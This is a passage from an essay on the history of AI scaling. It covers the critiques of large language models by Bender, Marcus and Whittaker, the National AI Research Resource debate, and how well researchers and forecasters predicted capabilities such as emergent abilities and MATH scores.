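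Money would then become the main limit. Companies' capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3% of US GDP, and took up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies doing much of the building. Lohn and Musser had compared the projected cost of a single model with the Apollo programme, which took 2.2% of GDP a year, to show how absurd the old trend would become. The 2026 figure covers the whole industry. To keep the leading companies' compute growing fourfold a year once they had used up their room to expand, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year. Epoch's analyst thinks that would be possible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth, and calls the scaling of compute "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". Epoch's trends page gives a more optimistic forecast, with growth continuing through 2030.

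Electricity currently mainly affects how quickly companies can build data centres. The largest draw close to a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and Epoch AI finds that a company can build one in about two years. To get power sooner for its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, xAI installed gas turbines just over the border in Mississippi. Epoch AI suggests xAI may have done this because it expected faster approval there.

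Developers may also stop making training runs longer, since a model that takes too long to train may be out of date when it is finished. According to Epoch AI, longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, but that would increase the demand for chips and money. Even if spending on chips stopped rising, companies would still add to their stock for years and the chips would keep improving, so growth in compute would probably slow rather than stop suddenly.

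## The view that scale was the wrong goal and concentrated power

Lohn and Musser expected developers to run out of money or chips. Other critics thought it was a mistake to pursue scale even while developers had enough of both. Some argued that making a model larger improves its text prediction but does not make it reliable or able to reason or understand language. Others argued that if researchers and governments treat scale as progress, the few companies that own the chips will set the research agenda and collect much of the public money.

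Several critics believed both that scale was the wrong goal and that it concentrated power. These claims are in some tension, though readers often treat them as one. If larger models don't lead to further progress, the companies' chips are worth less and owning them gives the companies less power. The argument about concentrated power is therefore strongest if scaling works.

### The stochastic parrot

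The best-known scientific objection came in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by a group led by Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team. The paper starts from the idea that language pairs form (the words themselves) with meaning (what a speaker uses them to convey). A language model trains only on form. It learns which words tend to go together, so it can produce fluent text without intending to communicate anything. The paper calls such a system, which strings words together by probability, a "stochastic parrot". Readers supply the meaning, because people make sense of any fluent text by imagining an author with beliefs and purposes.

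Bender and colleagues acknowledged that Transformers had kept improving with more parameters and data, while LSTMs had not noticeably improved with more parameters. But they questioned what the test scores measured, because a model can do well on a comprehension test by picking up accidental cues in the wording. In 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao found that BERT, a Google language model, scored 77% on a test of reasoning about arguments. When they changed the test so that the cues no longer helped, BERT did about as well as guessing.

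Bender and colleagues also worried that researchers were neglecting other approaches. About 26% of the papers they sampled from three leading language conferences since 2018 cited BERT. They thought researchers should have put some of this effort into methods that deal with meaning, and into datasets small enough for people to check, which would also suit languages with less text online. They recommended that researchers consider a model's environmental impact and financial cost before building it, and collect only as much data as they could document.

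Some of their evidence on emissions was weak. They repeated an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that an automated search for a better Transformer design had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than 50 times an average person's annual emissions. In April 2021 a group led by David Patterson at Google, where the search had taken place, calculated that the estimate was 88 times too high. Google had an interest in a low figure, but it also knew what hardware and method its researchers had used.

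### Marcus and the wall

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus challenged scaling laws directly in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus. He had argued for decades that AI should combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, in which a program applies explicit rules to any case that fits them, as algebra does. Neural networks learn from examples, and he thought they would keep failing on cases unlike those examples. Such failures might be acceptable in a program that tags holiday photographs, but not in one that drives a car or reads medical scans.

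Marcus pointed out that Kaplan and colleagues had measured how well models predict words, which is different from comprehension. He added that scaling laws were only observations and might stop holding, as Moore's Law arguably had begun to do. Both points were correct, but Kaplan's group had already largely conceded them. Marcus's bolder claim was that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns. He cited research from DeepMind and Google suggesting that models larger than GPT-3 were more fluent but had improved less in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

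Marcus also cited a test in which he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis asked GPT-3 to continue a story about a very thirsty person who pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 had the person drink it and die. His other example was a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon each time. A program built entirely on symbols beat the best neural networks there by about three to one. Marcus suspected that it won because players cannot memorise the dungeons.

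### How the predictions fared

No test score can settle whether a model understands language, because the answer depends partly on what "understanding" means. But both groups of critics also made claims that evidence from later systems could contradict.

Marcus's suggestion that reasoning was about to stall was wrong. In April 2022, a month after his essay, Google announced PaLM, which solved about 18% of a set of school arithmetic problems when the examples in its prompt gave only answers, and 57% when they showed the working. In July 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with systems that combined neural networks and formal proof software, similar to the hybrids Marcus favoured. A year later, a version of its Gemini language model reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary language.

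These results came only partly from size. By 2025 developers were also rewarding models in training for correct solutions and letting them work longer before answering. Marcus can also point out that many current models write and run computer programs, which manipulate symbols. But neural networks learned to write those programs largely through the methods he doubted.

In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. People still disagree about that claim, but it is easier to defend than his 2022 suggestion that the returns from scaling might already be running out.

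His doubts about reliability have held up better. In March 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model further trained on human feedback over answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. This suggests that much of the later gain in usefulness came from training methods. More capable models have not always been more truthful. In April 2025, on OpenAI's test of questions about public figures, its o3 model gave made-up information on 33% of questions, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. Driverless cars have done better than Marcus's essay might have led readers to expect. By April 2025 Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week. But its cars also rely on laser sensors and detailed maps, so they are a poor test of scaling.

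The record of *Stochastic Parrots* is also mixed. Models still sometimes depend on surface features of a question. When Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added an irrelevant sentence to arithmetic problems in 2024, scores fell by as much as 65 percentage points. The fall was under 20 points for o1-preview, one of the strongest models they tried, so better models were less easily misled.

The claim that a language model has no model of the world has held up less well. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity, and when they changed that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that suited the new position. So, at least in a simple closed game, a network trained only on form can learn something about what the form describes.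 Many leading models are now trained on images as well as text, so the premise that they learn only from words no longer applies to them. Neither the Othello result nor training on images shows that a model intends to communicate.

Bender and colleagues were more accurate about how people would use and respond to language models. They expected students to use the models to write term papers, and readers to see a mind behind fluent text. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, a Google engineer said publicly that the company's LaMDA model was sentient.

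### Gains without agreement on understanding

Defenders of large models could accept much of this criticism and still think the gains were real. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who led a research group at Google, argued in a December 2021 essay that statistical learning can amount to understanding, in any sense of the word that can be tested against evidence. If a model answers a question as a person who understood it would, a critic who denies that the model understands has to say what further test it would fail.

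This is a good reply for most purposes. A customer who wants a translation, or an official who wants to know whether a rival's model can find software flaws, needs to know what the model does. But a theory of how a model works can help predict where it will fail. Someone who won't check a model's answers has good reason to care whether it learned the task or a shortcut that works on the test.

Stanford's *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, published in August 2021 by Rishi Bommasani and more than 100 co-authors, took a position between the two sides. It gave the name "foundation model" to any model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. The Stanford group thought such models would become the basis for much of AI, but admitted that nobody understood well how they worked or when they failed. They also warned that when many products depend on one model,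 all of them can inherit its faults. They thought it was too early to rule out that future models might achieve understanding, especially models trained on more than text.

Stanford's report "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" proposed public investment as its main answer to the concentration of resources. It compared this investment to the Hubble Space Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider, scientific instruments too expensive for any one university, and welcomed the proposed national research cloud. Stanford had a stake in the idea because it had also proposed that cloud. Some researchers thought the name "foundation models" gave large language models too much credit. At Stanford's own workshop on the report, the Berkeley computer scientist Jitendra Malik called them castles in the air, with no foundation at all.

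### Whittaker on corporate capture

The political argument does not depend on a theory of meaning. Meredith Whittaker had worked at Google for over a decade and co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argued that the celebrated advances of the previous decade came mainly from concentrated data and compute rather than fundamental scientific breakthroughs. Enthusiasts for scaling such as Branwen explained recent progress similarly, but Whittaker was concerned about who controlled the data and compute.

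If leading research needs resources that only a few companies have, academics who want to do it must depend on those companies. The companies then influence which questions academics ask, and what the public and policymakers learn about AI. Whittaker compared this to the Cold War, when the US military shaped what American researchers studied and punished some who dissented.

Her account of the science leaves out the design of the network. Bender and colleagues reported that Transformers benefited from added parameters and LSTMs did not, so if they were right, design mattered as well as size. But the researchers who invented the Transformer worked mostly at Google, so this correction does little to weaken her point about power.

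Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 is the most famous example of the pressure Whittaker described. Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, a sympathetic account, reports that Google fired Gebru after she refused to take her name off a paper about large language models. Google said that she had resigned and that the paper ignored relevant research, including work on making large models more efficient. Her co-author Margaret Mitchell is listed on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". Companies often review their employees' papers before publication, but in this case a company that sold AI had tried to keep its own ethics researchers' names off a paper questioning one of its main lines of research.

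### How a public resource could become a cloud contract

The scientific objection is compatible with giving academics compute. Bender and colleagues reported, without objecting, that Strubell's group wanted governments to invest in public compute clouds. The political objection counts against funding academic compute if the money ends up with the large cloud companies.

In October 2021 the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), a second research institute, made this case in response to a consultation on the NAIRR. Whittaker was one of its four authors. They advised the task force to recommend against building shared research infrastructure at all, for these reasons:

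1. For the near future, only the large technology companies could provide enough compute, along with the software and tools that researchers needed to use it.
2. The government would therefore license the infrastructure from those companies, whatever it called the arrangement.
3. The companies would gain revenue, and researchers would become more dependent on their tools.
4. As the companies became part of a national research programme, the government would find it harder to regulate them.

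Critics of the National AI Research Resource drew much of their evidence from its supporters. They pointed to the NSCAI's preference for private partners over a government data centre. The commission's members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. John Etchemendy of Stanford had told Science magazine that a public supercomputer centre would be obsolete within a few years. A senior executive at Amazon's cloud business had praised the proposal while recommending Amazon's cloud for it. Whittaker told FedScoop that the plan amounted to "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech" (*Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*).

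The institutes also objected to describing competition with China as a technological cold war. If the United States' strength depends on its largest AI companies, those companies can describe any attempt to regulate them or break them up as a gift to China. The institutes wanted the National Science Foundation to spend the money on scholarships, research into AI's social effects, and forums where people harmed by AI systems could influence how organisations used those systems. They also wanted the foundation to stop letting companies help pay for its AI institutes.

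The first step in the institutes' argument was too strong. In May 2021, the US Department of Energy had opened Perlmutter, a supercomputer in California with about 6,000 A100 chips, about 16 times as many as France later used to train BLOOM. Public institutions could own machines of this size, although they had to buy the chips from Nvidia and much of the best-known AI software came from Google and Facebook. The institutes had better grounds for saying that the plan's supporters preferred to rent.

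### The task force's answer

In its interim report (2022), the NAIRR Task Force accepted much of the diagnosis. It wrote that "only the very largest private firms can participate" in some areas of AI, and that researchers were leaving universities for a small set of large corporations. But it proposed to meet the demand for compute, which the institutes had wanted the government to question.

Its plan combined public and commercial machines, so no single supplier would provide everything. The operator would be an independent organisation outside government, overseen by a board of governors and evaluated by outside experts. Proposals would go through an ethics review. Researchers at larger companies would get only limited access, for work in the public interest, and would have to publish their results. Under government oversight, the operator could sign contracts with companies. In comments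 that July, Stanford HAI (2022) was warier of opening the resource to business and warned that admitting even small companies at the launch could delay it.

These rules would have limited what companies could do with the resource, and the mix of suppliers would have reduced dependence on any one of them. Cloud companies could still have won a large share of the work. Andrew Moore, one of the task force's 12 members, ran the AI business at Google Cloud. He brought knowledge the task force needed, but his employer might also have bid for contracts.

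The task force's final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), proposed $2.6 billion, of which $2.25 billion was for computing and other resources that partner organisations would provide as services. If cloud companies had won half of the $2.25 billion, they would have received about $190 million a year. That would have been a small subsidy, since Amazon's cloud business alone took in about $80 billion in 2022. The stronger concern is that a generation of researchers would learn to work on the companies' systems and then find it hard to switch.

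The pilot that began in 2024 differed from both plans because companies mostly donated their services. This answers, for now, the objection that the programme would subsidise those companies, but it gives researchers another reason to depend on them. In Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024), Sarah Myers West of AI Now, who co-wrote the 2021 response, was still sceptical of the programme's aims.

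### Traces in official documents

The critics' concerns about bias and unequal access appear throughout the NAIRR documents, but their doubts about scale had much less influence. The NAIRR Task Force (2021) published the institutes' response along with the other submissions, then continued to plan the infrastructure the institutes had asked it to reconsider. Its interim report says that a lack of diversity among researchers contributes to biased systems, and proposes to reduce this by giving more people access to compute. Bender and colleagues had blamed bias partly on collecting more text than anyone could check, which wider access to compute would not change.

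The interim report also refers to "large foundational models" that developers can adapt to many tasks, which is close to Stanford's definition from nine months earlier. Fei-Fei Li was a member of the task force and one of the Stanford report's many authors. By January 2023 the task force had added a section on environmental sustainability and acknowledged in its summary that AI might have "negative social and environmental consequences". Both institutes had raised the environmental harm in 2021, in passages that also cited *Stochastic Parrots*, but so had many other people.

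Marcus's approach had some official support before he wrote his essay, since the NSCAI had already asked for research on hybrid systems.

On 4 October 2022, the White House science office published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. It set out protections against unsafe systems, discrimination and misuse of personal data, which were close to many of the critics' concerns. The blueprint was not binding, unlike the chip controls that BIS issued three days later.

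The political argument had more influence on competition policy, partly because the government hired people who made it. In November 2021 Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, appointed Whittaker, Myers West and Amba Kak as advisers on AI. They had written the NAIRR response with Brittany Smith of Data & Society weeks earlier. In 2024 the commission opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff reported in January 2025 that such deals could make it harder for AI developers to switch cloud providers and could limit other companies' access to compute. Khan had opposed concentrated power in technology well before 2021, so the inquiry might have happened without these advisers.

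### Later critiques of scale

Since 2024, critics have had to explain why scale deserves suspicion despite its large gains. Gaël Varoquaux, Sasha Luccioni and Whittaker made the fullest case in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024). They argued that smaller models often do just as well on practical tasks, that the demand for compute was growing faster than performance, and that the preference for scale drew attention away from important uses in health, education and climate research. Their evidence on practical tasks is useful for choosing a model for a particular job. It is less useful for deciding whether to build the largest models, because developers often train good small models on the output of larger ones.

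AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* accepts that companies found around 2012 that they could improve performance by applying more data and compute to existing methods. But it argues that the industry now treats scale as a stand-in for performance, which benefits the companies that own the most compute. *Capital and CHI* (2025) extends Whittaker's idea of capture to research on how people use computers, which usually needs much less compute than training language models.

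Tan and Thelen have recently argued that processing power, more than data, has become the crucial competitive resource for cloud companies. Buchanan made a similar argument to Washington in 2020 about competition between countries. According to *Platform power in AI*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 68% of the world's cloud market in 2024.

OpenAI and Anthropic became leading AI developers as newcomers, but AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* describes how both needed cloud partners to train and run their models. Microsoft gave OpenAI cheap computing power in return for billions of dollars in cloud commitments and a share of future revenue. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in early 2026, proposes regulating cloud computing because so much of the economy now depends on it. A government could adopt that proposal even if it thought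 larger models were worth building.

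## Whether the evidence of the time supported forecasts of capability

Whether larger models were worth building, or worth denying to a rival, depended on what they would be able to do, and in mid-2022 nobody had a formula for predicting that. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law let a developer estimate the loss of a model that used ten times as much compute as GPT-3. An official would rather have known whether such a model could find flaws in software or teach someone chemistry. Loss was a poor guide to either ability because it is an average over a huge range of text, very little of which concerns software flaws or chemistry.

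This gap would have mattered less if every skill improved as steadily as loss did, because the official could then have plotted the scores of existing models against their compute and extended the line. Researchers tested this method in 2022 and 2023 and found that its accuracy depends a great deal on the skill and on how they scored it.

### Smooth loss and abrupt skills

In February 2022 Ganguli and colleagues warned policymakers that the performance of small models may not predict what larger ones can do. Their clearest example was arithmetic. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter version managed 8% and the full model 80%. A forecaster extrapolating from the small models would have wrongly concluded that the full model could not do three-digit addition.

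Ganguli and colleagues gave two other cases. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, versions of Gopher below 6 billion parameters stayed under 30%, and the full model reached 60%. Google's models for writing short programs hardly improved over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from solving 6% of problems to 13% when their size doubled. They compared this to weather forecasting, where a single day is harder to predict than a season's average. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change quickly while average performance barely changes.

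A forecaster also has to think of the right task in advance. Ganguli and colleagues illustrated this by giving language models short descriptions of people arrested in Florida and asking whether each would reoffend. They thought nobody should use a language model for this, and no developer had trained one to do it. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a commercial program for scoring such risks. When the description included race, the model was also more than twice as likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants as for white ones, a slightly worse ratio than COMPAS's. Both the accuracy and the bias had grown with model size, which an official who tracked AI through a fixed list of tests would have missed.

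Ganguli and colleagues wanted academics and governments to have the means to examine large models directly, because studies of small ones might not reveal the same problems. They did not recommend better forecasting as the answer.

### Emergent abilities

BIG-bench was one of two large collections of evidence that appeared in June 2022. Researchers at many institutions contributed more than 200 tests to it, partly to extrapolate what future models could do. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the BIG-bench team proposed two measures of how scores change with model size, "linearity" for steady gains and "breakthroughness" for sudden ones. Tasks with steady gains included factual questions, and those with sudden gains included a modified form of arithmetic.

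*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) catalogued sudden gains in ability. It called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a typical chart of such an ability, scores stay near the level of guessing up to some amount of compute and then climb.

Wei and colleagues' best case against simple extrapolation was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its basic design was to blame. Chinchilla also failed. PaLM, which had much the same design and about eight times GPT-3's training compute, then beat chance. The largest models still scored no better than chance on dozens of BIG-bench tasks, and Wei and colleagues thought these were natural candidates for the next unexpected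 gains. A model's failure at a task in 2022 was therefore weak evidence that its successor would fail at it.

No one could say how much compute a given ability needed. GPT-3 models began to do three-digit addition at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, but LaMDA models needed about 10²³. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks on which GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice its size, scored near chance. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data might explain PaLM's results. In one study, training models to follow written instructions helped only those with at least 68 billion parameters, but another group soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model.

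### Whether the jumps are real

Wei and colleagues questioned some of their own examples because a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers can hide gradual progress. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that small models assigned more and more probability to the right answer while their scores stayed near zero or chance.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the reported jumps in capability come from how answers are scored, for example by counting an answer as correct only if every token is right. Since loss is a negative logarithm, the probability of getting one token right is e^(−loss). If mistakes are independent, the probability of getting all k tokens of an answer right is e^(−k × loss). When the answer is long, a small fall in loss can therefore greatly increase the probability of getting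 it right.

Suppose that a sum has a ten-digit answer, and that each new model is somewhat better at each digit:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The middle column falls steadily. The score in the right-hand column barely changes until the model is already good at single digits, then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, a model that gets 0.1% of whole answers right will score zero about nine times in ten and appear unable to do the task at all.

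Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 and related models on multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. When they scored whole answers but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified in BIG-bench appeared under just two of its 39 scoring methods. One requires the output to match the answer exactly, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model rates the right option highest. When they rescored LaMDA with a method that accounts for the probability the model gave each option, the jumps in its scores disappeared.

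Wei and colleagues argued that the lack of partial credit could not fully explain sudden jumps in performance, because many of the tasks were multiple-choice. But a model can raise its probability for the right option from 5% to 30% and still get no credit if it rates another option higher.

This argument is less helpful to someone who has to plan for what models will do. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer said that "with bigger models, you get better performance", but that there was no evidence of anything more. The strict score is often the useful one, though, because a program with one wrong line may not run, and a customer who needs a correct sum gains little from nine correct digits out of ten. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

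A forecaster with the right data can see some jumps in capability coming. If the answer to a three-digit addition has three digits and the errors are independent, GPT-3's scores imply that its chance of getting each digit right rose from under 22% to 43% and then 93% as the model grew. Those gains are large, but someone who knew the first two figures would not have been astonished by the third. However, few people outside OpenAI were looking at per-digit accuracy in 2020, and a forecaster would first have had to think of testing addition.

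Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, tested how well past results predict new ones by training a small neural network on 56,143 BIG-bench results from 51 models. When they hid results at random, the network explained more than 95% of the variation in them, and it did nearly as well on the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. When they hid whole families of models and whole tasks together, it explained 86%. Larger models were harder to predict. Ye and colleagues suspected that the network did well on tasks where performance jumps suddenly because its training data included other models that had made the same jump. Such a network would help an official estimate what one company's model could do once another company had built one of similar size, but it would help much less with the first model at a new size.

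### Bigger models that did worse

Extrapolation from small models can also be too optimistic. In June 2022 researchers opened the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. Entrants submitted sets of test questions, and the organisers ran them on models of many sizes from several companies. The organisers offered up to $100,000 for a task that showed a strong and important effect. Eleven entries won third prizes, and none won first or second.

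*Inverse Scaling* (2023), by Ian McKenzie and colleagues, traces the winning tasks to four causes:

- Larger models are more inclined to repeat memorised text. When the instructions asked for a version of a famous saying that ended in a different word, they tended to supply the original ending.
- They imitate faults in their training text more closely.
- They solve an easy problem that resembles the harder one in the question.
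- They draw the wrong lesson from examples that are correct but misleading.

In November 2022, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* reported that scores on six of the 11 tasks, which had fallen as models grew, rose again in still larger models. With one worked example in the prompt, the decline flattened out or reversed on all 11. So an official who had predicted further declines would also have been wrong. Similarly, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, larger versions of GPT-3 were more likely to repeat the misconceptions, but the largest Gopher model later did well on a multiple-choice version.

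Researchers still find exceptions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems on which larger models do worse, between 3.9% and 11.3% of each test. The effect it reports is very large, partly because the researchers measured it on problems where larger models had already done badly. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models become less accurate when they reason for longer.

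The loss formulas also had weaknesses. A 2024 replication by Besiroglu and colleagues corrected one of Chinchilla's three fits and found that DeepMind had rounded the published constants enough to bias predictions made with them. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that small choices in how researchers train models and fit curves can change the conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to check them. None of this overturned the finding that loss falls with compute. But an official who used DeepMind's formula in mid-2022 would have greatly overestimated its precision, and the correction did not come until 2024.

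### The forecasts for MATH

One forecasting failure of the period concerns MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American school mathematics competitions. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) found in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* that the best language model solved 6.9%. They also gave 20 of the problems to a few people. A student who did not like mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

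Hendrycks and colleagues then extended the trend, as a careful reader of scaling research might. Accuracy had risen from 5.4% to 6.9% across their four GPT-2 models as size grew about fifteenfold, or about 1.3 percentage points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases, to about 10³⁵ parameters. They reasonably called this impractical and concluded that the problem needed new algorithms.

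Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who had worked on the dataset, wanted to know what professional forecasters expected. In August 2021 he started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a prize pool of $5,000 for each of four tests. He reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*:

| Test | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
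| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both above the forecasters' 90% probability range. Steinhardt had thought their MATH forecasts were too bold. Progress was slower than they expected on only one test, which measured resistance to deliberate deception, an ability that matters for safety.

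The Hypermind forecasters had excuses, since the average payout was small and the platform limited how much uncertainty they could express. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, for a forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the best score would be above 50% in 2026, four years later.

The size of the miss was also partly due to luck. Google released the 50.3% result on the date the forecasts were for. The best published score before that was 6.9%, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecasts would have been too high. One benchmark on one date is a poor measure of a forecaster's judgement, although even the delayed result would have beaten the forecast for the following year.

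### Scale and method in Google's result

The record came from Minerva, which Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, made by giving PaLM more training. Because they started from three sizes of PaLM, it is possible to compare the effects of size and method:

| Parameters | PaLM | With mathematical training | With majority voting as well |
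|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The additional training used web pages and scientific papers in which Google had kept the mathematical formulas intact. In majority voting, the model attempts the same problem many times (64 for the largest model) and gives the most common answer.

Through scale alone, PaLM reached only 8.8%, less than the forecasters had expected. The smallest Minerva outscored the largest PaLM, which was more than 60 times its size, and with voting it scored exactly twice the forecast. The largest Minerva's mathematical training used 26 billion tokens and nearly quadrupled PaLM's score. By the usual formula, this training took about 8 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly 3% of the compute already spent on PaLM.

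But scale made the other methods more effective. Going from the smallest model to the largest added about seven points without mathematical training and about 25 with both improvements. The models also wrote out their working, and the benefit of doing so depended partly on size too. Hendrycks and colleagues had found in 2021 that writing out steps made their models less accurate. Wei and colleagues later reported that it began to help at around 10²³ FLOP of training compute.

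The 2021 projection failed because it assumed the method would not change. Minerva passed 40% with about 10²³ times fewer parameters than the trend required. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that progress would need something other than size, though the changes were much simpler than the phrase "new algorithms" suggests. The failed forecast is therefore poor evidence for the scaling hypothesis, although people have often cited it as support. It is better evidence that researchers had not yet learned what existing models could do with suitable training and different prompts.

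Chinchilla's record score on MMLU supports scaling more directly. The model had no special training for the test and improved on Gopher by using the same amount of compute more efficiently.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

Forecasts improved after earlier ones had proved too low. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt compared the results for June 2023 with predictions he had published in July 2022. The best score on MATH was 69.6%, slightly below the middle of his range, and the best score on MMLU was somewhat above the middle. He attributed the gain on MMLU mainly to the scale of GPT-4, and the gain on MATH to scale, more training data and training on worked solutions. Generalist forecasters with good records in other fields still tended to underestimate progress. Later results far exceeded the 2021 forecasts, which had put MATH at about 52% in 2025. OpenAI's o1 reached about 95%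 in September 2024.

OpenAI also became better at forecasting its own models' performance. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it described predicting the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. For the programming forecast it used the average logarithm of the success rate, which, consistent with Schaeffer's argument, changes more smoothly than the rate itself. But OpenAI said that some abilities remained hard to predict, and gave as an example an Inverse Scaling Prize task on which models had done worse as they got larger, until GPT-4 got it right.

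Compute remained a good guide to capability as long as developers used it in similar ways, but better methods steadily increased what a given amount could achieve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the central rate, a developer in 2025 could match a 2022 model with less than a twentieth of the compute. The researchers also estimated that most of the improvement up to 2023 had come from using more compute rather than from better methods.

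From 2024, reasoning training, which rewards a model for correct solutions and lets it work longer before answering, further weakened the link between initial training compute and capability. In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published an unusually clean comparison, in which it applied this kind of training to a base model without changing the model's size. The model's score on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. The method gives developers a new way to use compute, both in training and each time the model answers. But an official who knew only the FLOP used in the original training would have badly misjudged the result.

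The broadest measure is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests into one number. The best score rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. The compute used to train leading language models grew roughly fivefold a year throughout, so it cannot easily explain the change. Reasoning training is a likely cause. The index has since grown at a steady rate. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and growth of 15.5 points a year from there would give about 166 in early September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 167.

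Progress in particular skills is less regular. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Anthropic's Claude models have usually been better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than their overall index would suggest, although the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a forecast its author made in mid-January of the length of software task that the best model would be able to complete in half of its attempts that year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. By early March the forecast already looked clearly too low. Ganguli and colleagues had described a similar pattern in 2022, in which the average was predictable but the details were surprising. But the index is an average of tests that people chose, and its points have no fixed meaning, so a steady rise in it doesn't imply equally steady changes in what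 AI can do in the world.

### What an official could reasonably have believed in mid-2022

The evidence supported forecasts that loss would keep falling with more compute, at least for the next generation or two of models, and that those models would do better on most tests. It also gave officials reason to expect some abilities that nobody had predicted, including harmful ones. Chinchilla and Minerva had already shown that compute was not the only cause of progress.

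There was much less support for forecasts that a particular ability would arrive by a particular date. A 2022 forecast that language models would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 turned out to be right, but no one could have derived it from the scaling laws, and the published trend for MATH suggested slower progress. The history of AI tests offered a better argument, because models had often mastered them sooner than anyone expected. A commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication, and suggested using such cases as a baseline. That reasoning supports a wide range of outcomes, in which fast progress would not be extreme, and does not depend on scale being the cause.

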